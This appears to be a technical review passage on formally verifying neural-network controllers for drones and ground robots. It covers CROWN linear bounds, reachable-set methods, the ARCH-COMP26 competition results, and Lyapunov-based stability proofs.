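For a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces each ReLU with a line, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight, until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. It first needs a range for every neuron's input, which it gets by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. Li and colleagues say that a backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient and gives much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic.

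The same method can handle a software limit that clips the command. Everett and colleagues express the clipping as two extra ReLU layers at the end of the network, so the verifier analyses the clipped command. The extra layers make the computed bounds somewhat looser.

### Why the bounds blow up

Suppose the drone moves at exactly the commanded velocity and the policy updates twice a second. The next position error is then

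x + 0.5u = x − 0.5x

so the error halves at every update. Now suppose that the tool passes on only the range of the command. It has x in [−1, 1] and u in [−1, 1], and it treats the two as independent, so it computes [−1.5, 1.5] for the next error. The truth is [−0.5, 0.5]. After ten updates the computed bound is about 58 m, while the true error is at most 1 mm.

The calculation fails because it includes cases this network never produces, such as commanding a drone 1 m to the right of its target to fly further right. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that this approach essentially treats the network as an adversary. An inner layer alone can't bound position against an adversary either, so analysing the network adds little if the tool discards the link between state and command.

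Substituting the line bounds into the equation for the next state before computing its range solves this problem. In the example, the next error lies within 0.25 m of (0.75 − 0.5α)x. The table shows the result for three choices of α.

| Bounds on the command | Range of the command | Next error | Largest error after ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval only | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | 58 m |
| Lines, α = 0 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | 1 m |
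| Lines, α = 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] | 6 cm |
| Lines, α = 1 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 mm |

The choice of α that gives the loosest range for the command gives the exact bound on the vehicle's next state. A designer who judges a network verifier only by how tightly it bounds the network's output could therefore pick the wrong settings for a closed loop. Everett and colleagues avoid this by optimising over the next state directly. For a linear vehicle model, this optimisation is a linear program, and if the current set of states is a box, a simple formula gives the solution.

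*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) also preserves the link between state and command, but does so by forcing CROWN's upper and lower lines to have the same slope. The command is then a linear function of the state plus an error interval, which is the form the tool already uses for the vehicle. According to the paper, closely related earlier tools lose this link at every update because they convert the state to plain intervals before bounding the network.

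Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, keep boxes but bound the network over each face separately, because only states on a face can push that face outwards. They tested this on a four-state vehicle steering around an obstacle, and the sets were much smaller than when they bounded the network over the whole box. A faster version, which computes the lines once for the whole box and evaluates them on each face, was almost as tight and took about as long as the whole-box method. However, the argument assumes that the network updates its command continuously. If the command is held between updates, a vehicle on a face may still be following a command that the network computed when the vehicle was elsewhere in the box.

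### Bounding the motion between updates

After bounding the command, the tool must solve the vehicle's equations for a whole set of states. Many tools use Taylor models, each a polynomial plus an interval guaranteed to contain its error. Shen and Chou treat the held command as an extra state with zero rate of change, then advance the set in steps much shorter than the control interval.

A small example shows how a tool can prove the error interval correct without knowing the solution. Suppose a drone's speed obeys v′ = −v, its starting speed v₀ lies between −1 and 1 m/s, and the step is 0.1 seconds. The tool guesses that

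v(t) = v₀(1 − t) + e(t),  with |e(t)| ≤ 0.006

The true solution equals v₀ minus the integral of v. Putting the guess into that integral gives

v₀(1 − t) + v₀t²/2 − ∫e

The last two terms add up to at most 0.005 + 0.0006 = 0.0056, which is within the guessed interval. This proves the solution satisfies the bound throughout the step, including between updates. If the result had not fitted, the tool would have enlarged the interval and repeated the check. At the end of the step the speed is 0.9v₀ to within 0.006 m/s, so the bound still depends on the starting speed v₀.

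High-degree polynomials give tighter bounds, but the number of terms grows quickly with the number of states. Shen and Chou therefore keep only linear terms and a limited set of quadratic ones, so that storage grows with the square of the number of states.

Zonotopes solve a related problem with boxes. Suppose that the vehicle's equations rotate a square set of states by 45 degrees in each step. A box drawn around the rotated square has to be 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide. A zonotope is a centre c plus a sum of vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own factor:

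c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …,  with every β between −1 and 1

The tool rotates a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and generators. Each new disturbance adds generators, so the tool occasionally has to replace them with fewer generators that define a slightly larger set containing the original.

The factors can also keep the state and the command linked. If x = β₁ and u = −β₁, then x + 0.5u is exactly 0.5β₁. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) uses shared symbols in this way for the network and the vehicle. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) adds linear constraints on the factors and can compute the exact reachable set when the vehicle model is linear. For a ReLU network, the exact set may consist of many pieces, because each neuron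 whose input can change sign may cut the set in two.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the factors, so they can describe curved sets. Xie and Alanwar explain that addition and multiplication are exact in this form, but smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid still need a polynomial approximation and an error bound. Most tools use a Taylor expansion about the centre of the set, which can fail on wide sets. For the activation function tanh, the series about zero converges only for inputs smaller than about 1.57 in magnitude, and beyond that, adding terms eventually makes the approximation worse. In their most extreme example, 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1], a degree-10 Taylor bound is 30 million times wider than the function's true range. A Chebyshev approximation of the same degree, which fits the function across the whole interval, gives a bound only 1.3 times as wide as the true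 range. The alternative is to keep the Taylor expansion and use smaller sets.

### Splitting the starting set

Splitting a set into pieces makes every approximation tighter. In the two-neuron example, a single cut at x = 0 removes the approximation error, because neither neuron's input changes sign within a piece. Plain intervals also tighten with more cuts, but more slowly. With N equal pieces, the interval bound on the next error is 0.5 + 1/N, so ten pieces reduce it from 1.5 m to 0.6 m.

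Splitting the set is manageable for one state but not for twelve. Dividing each of a quadrotor's twelve states into ten pieces would make a trillion boxes, and even cutting each state once would make 4,096. Tools therefore try to split only where it helps. Li and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies the width of the set in each direction by the slope of the computed bound, then cuts along the direction with the largest product. Everett and colleagues also use simulated flights, and split the pieces whose computed sets extend furthest beyond the simulated ones. The vehicle study with separate faces splits the set at every update, not only at the start.

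The benefit of splitting varied widely in Shen and Chou's measurements. In one test, using eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed set by 70% and slightly more than doubled the computing time. On a robot arm with 40 states, 64 pieces reduced the two widths of the hand's position set by only 4% and 20%. With 512 pieces the reductions were 13% and 27%, and the sets were still about 50% wider than those from sampled motions. Part of that gap may be reachable states that sampling missed. In long quadrotor calculations, the share of runs in which the computed set became infinite fell from 42% to 24% when only roll, pitch and yaw were split.

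### Working backwards

A tool can also start from the unsafe region and compute which states could lead to it. The vehicle is safe for the period covered if none of its starting states is among them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes two versions of this calculation. For a collision, the set must include every state from which at least one disturbance leads to the unsafe region. For a goal, it may include only states from which every disturbance leads to the goal. Any error in approximating the set must therefore make it too large for a collision and too small for a goal.

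Calculating backwards through a neural network is hard because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so many different states can produce the same command. FABRIC's algorithm therefore combines backward reachable sets with forward ones.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the grid method Fisac and colleagues used to find their recovery region, can also solve the backward problem, but its grid grows exponentially with the number of states. With 100 grid points per state, a two-state model needs 10,000 points and a twelve-state quadrotor model would need 10²⁴.

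### Training a controller that is easier to verify

Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Shen and Chou train a controller to track reference signals and add a penalty for large reachable sets. For each training flight, they add up the widths of the computed sets over all states and time steps. The penalty is the average of log(1 + total width). Because their whole reachability calculation is differentiable, training can adjust the weights to reduce both this penalty and the tracking error.

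Over long flights, an untrained network produces reachable sets so large that the penalty gives no useful guidance. Training therefore begins with a single step and gradually lengthens the flights. In tests on 1,000 random starting sets, covering a pushing task and a quadrotor, the penalty produced much smaller reachable sets with a slight loss of accuracy.

Training of this kind can shrink the computed sets by making the controller bring nearby flights closer together, or by making the network easier to approximate, for example with fewer neurons whose inputs change sign. Neither guarantees safety, because a small set can still overlap a wall. The designer has to verify the finished network against the actual obstacles.

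### Adding the inner layer to the calculation

So far the example drone has reached its commanded velocity instantly. To include an inner layer, the designer adds its equations to the vehicle's and bounds the network as before. With the velocity loop v′ = −5(v − u) and a command held for half a second, the state at the next update is

next x = x + 0.316u + 0.184v
next v = 0.918u + 0.082v

An uncertainty of 1 m/s in the starting speed contributes only 0.08 m/s to the uncertainty in the next speed, while the same uncertainty in the command contributes 0.92 m/s. The inner layer therefore shrinks the part of the set that comes from the vehicle's earlier motion, but barely reduces the part that comes from loose bounds on the network.

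When the policy updates more often, the uncertainty has less time to shrink between updates. At 50 Hz, a body-rate loop with a bandwidth of 40 rad/s leaves 45% of the starting uncertainty after each update interval, while the velocity loop above leaves 90%.

A digital inner layer also adds a faster clock. If it runs at 500 Hz, the tool has to model 2,500 inner updates in a five-second flight, and the dependency problem can return at each one. In the simplest digital version of the body-rate loop, each inner update subtracts 8% of the rate error, which multiplies the error by 0.92. A tool that treats the error and the correction as independent multiplies its bound on the error by 1.08 instead. After ten inner updates, the true error has shrunk to 43% of its starting value, while the computed bound has more than doubled. When the loop is linear, the tool can easily avoid this by combining the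 ten updates into one matrix before applying it to the set.

The extra states are harder to avoid. If we assume a drone follows velocity commands perfectly, its model needs only three position states. Including its real dynamics raises that to at least twelve, plus one for each integral term in the PID loops and one for each held command.

A designer can instead keep the three-state model and add the tracking error as a disturbance. If the inner layer keeps the velocity error below 0.2 m/s, the error can move the example drone by up to 10 cm between updates. If the tool preserves the link between state and command exactly, the bound on position error halves at each update and then grows by 10 cm, so it settles at 20 cm. This takes much less computation than modelling the inner layer, but it allows for a tracking error that always acts in the worst direction. It also requires a tracking bound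 that holds for the network's actual commands. The reachability calculation can help establish one, because its bounds on successive commands limit how far the command can jump.

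## What the reachability tools have and have not verified

Each year, developers of reachability tools run them on a shared set of problems in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results for systems controlled by neural networks. Four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted twelve problems on the same server. The developers chose their own settings for each problem, and the organisers do not rank the tools.

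### A quadrotor that climbs one metre

The quadrotor problem uses the usual twelve states. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 9,300 weights and biases. Every 0.1 seconds, the network reads the state and sets the thrust and the roll and pitch torques, while the yaw torque stays at zero. Each position coordinate can start anywhere within 0.4 m of zero, and each velocity coordinate anywhere within 0.4 m/s of zero. The attitude angles and body rates start at exactly zero. The drone has to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 m within five seconds, which is fifty network updates.

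| Tool | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved | 33 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved, after cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces | 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | Proved only for a starting range 100 times narrower in each dimension | 10 s |
| immrax | No result reported | – |

CORA was about a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach. CORA's polynomial zonotopes can describe curved sets, which may explain why it needed fewer pieces. The hardware may also have contributed to the speed difference, because CROWN-Reach can use graphics processors and the server's specification lists none.

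JuliaReach covered only a trillionth of the starting set's volume, because the part it covered is a hundred times narrower in each of the six dimensions in which the set has width. Covering the rest with boxes of the same size, at ten seconds each, would take about 300,000 years. Simulations indicate that the controller is correct, and two other tools proved it, so the limitation is in JuliaReach's bounds.

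### What the quadrotor proof leaves out

The model has no wind, drag or sensor noise. It assumes that the mass is known exactly and that the motors carry out every network command instantly, however large. The requirement covers only height, so a drone could drift sideways into a wall while climbing and still meet it.

The starting set is also unrealistic because it requires the drone to be perfectly level and not rotating, and strictly speaking, no real flight starts that way. The competition's other twelve-state vehicle, an aeroplane, can start with roll, pitch and yaw anywhere between 0 and 1 radian, but its controller fails, and CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation within seven seconds. The competition therefore contains no proof for a twelve-state vehicle that starts with a range of tilts.

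Even a small modelling error could matter for the quadrotor. Suppose a low battery reduces thrust by 5%. Near hover, the drone then accelerates downwards at about 0.5 m/s² unless the network compensates. This network has no memory, so it can only respond to the current height error and can't build up a correction over time as the integral term of a PID loop does. To stay within 6 cm of its target, it would have to add more than 8 m/s² of upward acceleration per metre of error. The published result doesn't show whether it does. Kaufmann and colleagues named battery voltage among the main causes of their tracking errors in real flight, so the result leaves out an ordinary flight condition.

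One of the ground-vehicle problems does include a disturbance. A car, modelled as a unicycle with speed as a fourth state, has to reach a small target region within ten seconds, and its acceleration can differ from the commanded value by up to 0.0001 m/s². CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took 7 to 11 seconds to prove that it does. A 3 m/s gust accelerates a drone like the one Kaufmann and colleagues used by more than 1 m/s², over ten thousand times as much.

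### Two controllers for the same robot

In another problem, a ground robot with four state variables has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after six seconds. It starts at rest somewhere in a 20 cm square, with its heading known exactly. The organisers supplied two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error. The other was trained by a robust method that represents uncertainty about the state as a set and adjusts the weights using the whole set instead of single points.

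| Tool | Ordinary controller | Robustly trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | 33 s, 225 pieces |

Since the robot, the task and the network size are the same, the difference must come from the weights. Choosing the right training method saved more time here than choosing the right tool. The size of the saving is less certain, because it was about 180-fold for CORA but only sixfold for CROWN-Reach. CORA's developers also worked on this training method, so it may suit CORA best. But JuliaReach also benefited, going from failure to a proof in under eight seconds. Results from a single pair of networks for a four-state robot can't show how much robust training would help on a quadrotor.

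### Frequent updates and awkward requirements

The cart-pole problem has only four states, yet just one of the four tools verified any part of it. A cart moves along a rail to balance a pole, and its network updates every 0.02 seconds. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart has to stay within 1 mm of the middle, with the pole's angle and angular velocity also within 0.001 of zero. CORA proved this in 227 seconds, but only for a starting range cut to 40% of its width in each dimension, which leaves under 3% of the volume. CROWN-Reach could neither prove nor disprove it, and there are no reported results for the other two tools.

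Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high update rate makes the bounds looser. A ten-second run has 500 updates, compared with 50 for the quadrotor, and small errors compound. If each update widened the computed set by an extra 1%, the set would be 1.6 times its correct width after 50 updates and 145 times after 500. The very tight target probably adds to the difficulty.

A spacecraft docking problem shows that a simple vehicle model isn't enough for verification either. The model is linear with four states, and the network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. No tool has solved the full problem, which the organisers attribute to this nonlinear requirement. CORA's computed sets grew out of control even though its simulated runs looked stable. JuliaReach proved a version with half the range of starting velocities.

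The tools also gave different results for a pendulum, because they analysed different systems. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled a digital controller that holds each command for 0.05 seconds, and proved that the pendulum enters its safe range on time. immrax can only model a network that updates continuously, and a simulated pendulum with continuous updates missed the deadline. Both results are correct for the system modelled, so a designer can't assume that a proof for continuous feedback carries over to a digital controller, or the reverse.

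### Little change since 2025

The organisers describe the networks as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than twelve inputs or six outputs. Other tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but here each tool also has to track the vehicle's motion through dozens or hundreds of interactions with the network.

The 2026 competition reused the 2025 problems and hardware, so the two years are easy to compare. The four returning tools proved, disproved and left undecided nearly the same cases, and improved mainly in speed. After a rewrite of its libraries, JuliaReach needed 14 minutes instead of 40 for a double pendulum and 7 seconds instead of 16 for the car. The 2025 competition had also reused the previous year's problems, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reported comparable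 results, with slightly faster times for some tools.

A fixed set of problems can hide progress on harder ones, and the competition's organisers want future problems to have larger networks and richer vehicle models. New work still uses the same controllers. For example, *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier based on splitting sets and tests it on the competition's quadrotor, attitude-control, docking and navigation networks, among others.

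### Faster analysis on a graphics card

Speed has improved more outside the competition. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, runs many reachability calculations in parallel on a graphics card. In a test on a neural network that predicts a system's next state, with 128 starting sets and ten time steps, DiffReach was about a hundred times faster than CROWN, and its sets were only slightly larger. On a quadrotor model in continuous time, immrax was a little faster than DiffReach but returned infinite sets in up to 95% of cases.

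Their largest test had 72 states, twelve for each of six quadrotors, which flew in different directions while spring-like forces pulled them towards the centre of the group. DiffReach bounded two seconds of this flight in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The computed position sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated flights. This is impressive for a model of this size, but the starting uncertainty was only 0.05 in position and velocity. Shen and Chou describe no neural controller for the swarm, so the test mainly shows that the tool can handle many vehicle states.

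Long flights under a neural controller were much harder to bound tightly. The controller in these tests had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. At the standard flight length, the computed set typically had 1.9 times the volume of the box around sampled flights. At five times that length, the ratio was 18.6, or 6.2 when the tool split the starting set into eight pieces. The bounds are tighter than these ratios suggest. If the volume covers all twelve states, a factor of 18.6 is about 28% extra width in each dimension.

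The infinite sets, which the ratios leave out, are a bigger problem. Even with splitting, they occurred in 24% of the long runs, and an infinite set proves nothing. A designer could split further, but Shen and Chou still list long flights and vehicles that make contact with objects among the method's open difficulties.

The speed also makes it possible to use reachable sets during planning. In simulation, Shen and Chou's planner penalised plans whose reachable sets were large or unsafe. Under large disturbances, it succeeded more often than a planner that ignored reachable sets and used ordinary networks, especially on the quadrotor. Part of this advantage comes from the networks, which had been trained to keep the computed sets small. The only hardware test was on a robot arm that pushed an object and replanned about ten times per second. The guarantees apply only to the learned model of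 the system, so a designer would have to add a bound on that model's error before relying on them.

DiffReach ran on a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090. A drone with a 180 MHz processor, like the one Cao and colleagues flew, would need a computer on the ground to run the analysis.

### A gliding drone with eleven neurons

The competition's quadrotor has simple equations because its model leaves out the air. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, studied a vehicle whose model has to include it. Their simulated drone is a few centimetres across and glides like the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. It steers by shifting its centre of mass, which changes how it pitches. The model is two-dimensional and has six states.

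The controller has to keep the drone on a straight downward path. Every 0.5 seconds, a network with hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 neurons sets a new position for the centre of mass. The network has only 77 weights and biases and was trained to imitate a PID controller.

Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that, from any starting state, the drone eventually comes close to the path and stays close forever. No available tool could express this for the full system, so they proved two simpler kinds of claim.

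The first concerned the network alone. They stated properties in a language called Vehicle and checked them with a verifier called Marabou. One property was that whenever the drone is more than a certain distance above the path, the network pitches it down. For the ordinary network, Marabou could prove this only for distances of at least 46, in the model's units of length. For a network trained to resist small changes in its inputs, the figure was 30, and the best of their other training methods reduced it to 27. The matching property below the path held only from 42 upwards for every network.

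These distances are very large given that the horizontal positions in the training data ranged only from about 0.5 to 42. Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful. The result Marabou proved for the ordinary network may not apply to any states at all. If the heights in the training data went no higher than 4.29, the highest start in their later reachability test, then no state can be more than about 46 above the path, which is too close for the result to apply.

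They used CORA to check the second kind of claim, which concerned the closed loop. The drone started at a height between 1.43 and 4.29, with the other five states fixed, and had to be within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds. CORA proved this for the robustly trained network but not for the ordinary one. Kessler and colleagues caution that one network may have learned to steer better than the other, so they can't credit the whole difference to robustness.

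The full aerodynamic equations have so many nonlinear terms that their derivative matrices exceeded what MATLAB could handle, so the team simplified the formula for the angle at which air meets the wing. They also cut the starting range into pieces and advanced the sets in steps of 0.01 seconds. Even with these workarounds, some calculations took more than eight hours, and the sets grew uncontrollably when the team gave a second state a range of starting values.

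CORA needed only 33 seconds for the quadrotor, whose network has more than a hundred times as many weights as the glider's. The bottleneck in the glider study was the vehicle's equations, so a smaller network would hardly have helped. Adding realistic aerodynamics to the quadrotor problem could cause the same difficulty. Even the glider's model leaves out turbulence, which a drone weighing about as much as a seed would encounter on most days.

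### Verified controllers and flown controllers

Network size is not the main obstacle to verification for the smallest drones, although verification researchers often describe it that way. The networks that Cao and colleagues flew have fewer hidden neurons than the competition's quadrotor network.

| Controller | Hidden neurons | Updates per second | Updates in the test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
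| ARCH-COMP quadrotor | 192 | 10 | 50 | Proof by two tools |
| ARCH-COMP car | 500 | 5 | 50 | Proof by three tools |
| ARCH-COMP ground robot | 128 | 5 | 30 | Proof by two or four tools, depending on training |
| Gliding drone | 11 | 2 | 40 | Proof for one network, with one uncertain starting state |
| Cao and colleagues' quadrotor | 4 to 64 | 50 or 100 | 250 or 500 in five seconds | Statistical verification and real flights |

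The flown networks update much more often. At 50 Hz, a ten-minute flight contains 30,000 updates. The longest proof in the competition covers 500 and needed a reduced starting range. A reachability proof can still be useful for a short manoeuvre, such as a landing or a pass through a gap. For a whole flight, the designer would have to show that the reachable set eventually returns inside an earlier one, as Carrilho da Cunha did for a body-rate loop that contained no network.

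Controller size matters for drones that use cameras, because a controller with at most twelve inputs can't read an image with thousands of pixels. The competition's controllers instead receive the exact state, so its proofs also don't cover errors in estimating that state from sensors.

The tested quadrotors also differ from most real ones in their inner layer. None of the tests covers a network that commands a conventional inner layer with its own tracking error. In the competition, the network sets thrust and torques at 10 Hz with nothing between it and the motors, whereas typical autopilots run their body-rate loops at 400 to 500 Hz. Shen and Chou's quadrotor network receives a velocity command and outputs thrust and torques, so it replaces the inner layer. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) instead assumes that the drone reaches every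 commanded tilt instantly. Its network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons and commands tilt and thrust to a linear model with six states.

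## Proving stability and lasting safety of a learned controller

A reachability proof may cover only five seconds of flight, but a drone may have to hover until its battery runs low. Extending the proof to a whole flight would mean bounding tens of thousands of control updates, far more than current tools can handle. With a Lyapunov function, the proof only has to cover a single update from every state in a region. If every such update lowers the function's value and keeps the vehicle in the region, the same argument applies to every later update.

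### A condition on one update

Let g(x) be the state one update after x, with the network in control. The Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. The designer chooses a box B around the target and a level ρ, and tries to prove the condition that Li and colleagues give for a discrete-time system:

for every x in B, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B

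Here κ, between 0 and 1, is the smallest fraction by which V must fall at each step. Let S be the states in B where V is below ρ. A vehicle in S moves to a state in B with a lower V, so it never leaves S. It also converges to the target, because each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ. S is therefore a proven part of the region of attraction, the set of all starting states from which the vehicle converges to the target.

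In continuous time, the slope of V replaces the difference between two updates:

∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x)

The barrier condition that safety filters enforce in flight is weaker:

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)  wherever h(x) ≥ 0

This condition keeps the vehicle in the safe set but doesn't bring it to any particular place, so a drone that drifts around a room forever can satisfy it. Here the designer proves in advance that the network's own commands satisfy the condition throughout the region, instead of correcting them in flight.

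### A controller with three neurons

Suppose a network reads a drone's position error x in metres and sets its velocity twice a second, and the drone follows the command instantly. The network is

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

The first two neurons give u = −x, as in the earlier example. The third is the kind of flaw that training can leave outside the range of its data. It weakens the correction above 2 m and cancels it completely at 4 m. The next error, x + 0.5u, is

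0.5x if x ≤ 2,  and 1.5x − 2 if x > 2

From 3 m the drone moves to 2.5 m, then 1.75 m, and after that the error halves each time. From 4 m it stays where it is, and from 5 m it moves away.

With V = x², a box from −5 to 5, ρ = 9 and κ = 0.2, the ratio of the next V to the current V never exceeds 6.25/9, or about 0.69, for errors below 3 m. This is below the permitted 0.8, which proves that every start within 3 m converges.

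The proof works even though V increases at 5 m, because the condition exempts states where V is at least ρ. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduced this exemption. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, and certified only the largest level set of V that fitted inside it. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the new condition certifies a whole square, while the older approach certifies only the circle inside it, or 79% of the area. In six dimensions, a ball would fill only 8% of the cube around it.

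The choice of V also limits the region where we can prove convergence. In the three-neuron example, every negative starting point converges, but x² is symmetric, so we can't use it to prove convergence from beyond 4 m on either side. An asymmetric V could cover more of the negative side, which is one reason to train V as a second network.

Wind adds a term to the condition. Li and colleagues require

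V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the disturbance and never exceeds ν. If ρ is at least ν/κ, the vehicle can't leave the set. Suppose wind moves the drone by up to 10 cm per update, and the drone starts within 2 m. Since (0.5x + w)² ≤ 0.5x² + 2w², the condition holds with κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.02, and the smallest set it certifies is x² ≤ 0.04. The drone therefore stays within 20 cm if it starts there. The step-by-step reachability calculation settled at the same 20 cm, but this inequality covers every future update at once.

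### The learn-and-check loop

Designers usually train the controller and the Lyapunov function together, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Start with two networks, one for the controller and one for V.
2. Search the box for a state that violates the condition.
3. Add any violation to the training data and retrain both networks on it.
4. When the search finds nothing more, ask a verifier to prove that no violation exists.

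In the three-neuron example, the search might find the violation at 5 m. Retraining could lower the third neuron's weight from 2 to 1.5, and the drone would then move from 5 m to 4.75 m. The false resting point would shift from 4 m to 6 m, outside the box. No violation would remain with κ reduced to 0.05.

Early systems ran an exact but slow solver inside the training loop. Yang and colleagues replaced it with a fast search that follows the gradient towards larger violations, and ran the verifier only after training. They also built part of the proof into the networks. Their controller subtracts its output at the target from its output at the current state, so the target is always a resting point, and it clips the command to the actuator limits.

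The loop needs a good starting point, so *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds a first stage that trains V to approach 1 at the edge of the region of attraction. This stage draws training states from both inside and outside the current estimate of the region and enlarges the training box as simulated runs reach further. Random sampling would rarely find the region, which fills under 1% of the final box for a cart balancing a pole. Without the first stage, the loop failed on both the cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, a simplified drone that moves in a vertical plane. Every sampled run converged after the first stage alone, but the gradient search still found violations.

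### Checking a whole region

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch-and-bound. For each box, it computes a lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds. If the bound is positive, it discards the box; otherwise, it splits the box in two. It also discards boxes where V is certain to be at least ρ. The proof is complete when no boxes remain. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics card can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

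For the three-neuron controller, the margin is 0.8V(x) − V(g(x)). Between 1 and 2 m this equals 0.55x², which is positive, so the condition holds. But a tool that bounds the two terms separately computes a lower bound of 0.8 × 1² − 0.25 × 2², or −0.2, which is too low to prove the condition. Splitting the interval at 1.5 m gives lower bounds of 0.24 and 0.8, which prove the condition on both pieces.

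Continuous-time conditions are harder to check because they contain the gradient of V, which is a neural network. The verifier has to bound the derivative of V with respect to each state variable, multiply it by that variable's rate of change, and add the products. Li and colleagues developed tighter bounds for these derivatives in their two-stage work, but they name the poor fit of linear bounds to the products as the main remaining obstacle in higher dimensions.

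*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on first and second derivatives to tighten the result on each piece. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies linear bounds to barrier functions.

### Close to the equilibrium

Branch-and-bound is least effective near the target, where V and its decrease both fall to zero, so any error in the bound is larger than the margin. In the example, the piece from 0 to b has a computed bound of −0.25b², which is negative however small b is, so repeated halving shrinks the unproven gap but never eliminates it. After eight halvings, the gap has shrunk from 2 m to under 1 cm.

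The same process takes much more computation in higher dimensions. If a cube around the target contains a second cube half as wide, filling the space between them with cubes a quarter as wide as the outer one takes two small cubes in one dimension and 4,032 in six.

The usual remedy is to leave out a small set where V is below some level c₁ and prove that V falls everywhere between c₁ and a larger level c₂. If flights also can't leave the box, every flight that starts with V below c₂ enters the small set and stays there. A hovering drone, for example, ends up within perhaps a centimetre of its target but may never settle exactly on it.

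Another remedy uses the linearised equations near the target. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a magnetically levitated iron ball. The solver dReal proved the condition outside a small region around the equilibrium, and an eigenvalue calculation showed that the linearised system inside that region was stable. Stable eigenvalues alone prove convergence only from a neighbourhood of unknown size, so a designer who uses this method must also show that the neighbourhood covers the region excluded from dReal's proof.

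### Training on the verifier's bound

Networks trained on individual violations can be slow to verify because, even if they satisfy the condition at every state, their bounds may be so loose that the verifier has to make a huge number of cuts. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains on the bounds. The training data are boxes that cover the whole region, and the loss penalises every box whose bound still allows a violation. After each pass, the software cuts the difficult boxes in two, in whichever direction reduces the loss most.

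For a planar quadrotor whose controller reads the exact state, this training cut verification time from 1.1 hours with Yang and colleagues' method to 49 seconds. The proven region had 16 times the volume, equivalent to about 1.6 times the width in each of six dimensions. Li and colleagues report only a fivefold speed-up for a planar quadrotor in their verifier tutorial, so the gain probably depends on the settings.

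Shi and colleagues also verified a version with output feedback, in which the controller receives only sensor readings and a second network estimates the state. The verifier has to cover estimation errors as well as states, and each error adds a dimension. Verification took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9, and the region was 164 times larger. Yang and colleagues had published the first neural proofs of this kind, for a pendulum and a planar quadrotor. Those proofs allowed for uncertainty about the initial state but not for continuing sensor noise.

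### Results for quadrotors and ground vehicles

| System | States | What the proof covers | Time | Input limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking (Li and colleagues, two-stage) | 2 | Convergence to a small set | 4 s | Yes |
| Cart-pole (same method) | 4 | Convergence to a small set | 21 h | Yes |
| Planar quadrotor (Shi and colleagues) | 6 | Convergence to the target | 49 s | Yes |
| Planar quadrotor (two-stage) | 6 | Flights never leave one set | 58 h | Yes |
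| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues, below) | 10 | Nearby flights converge while inside a region | 11 min, including training | No |
| Quadrotor (two-stage) | 12 | No proof, only sampled flights | – | Yes |

Every controller in the table reads the exact state, and none of the proofs allows for wind.

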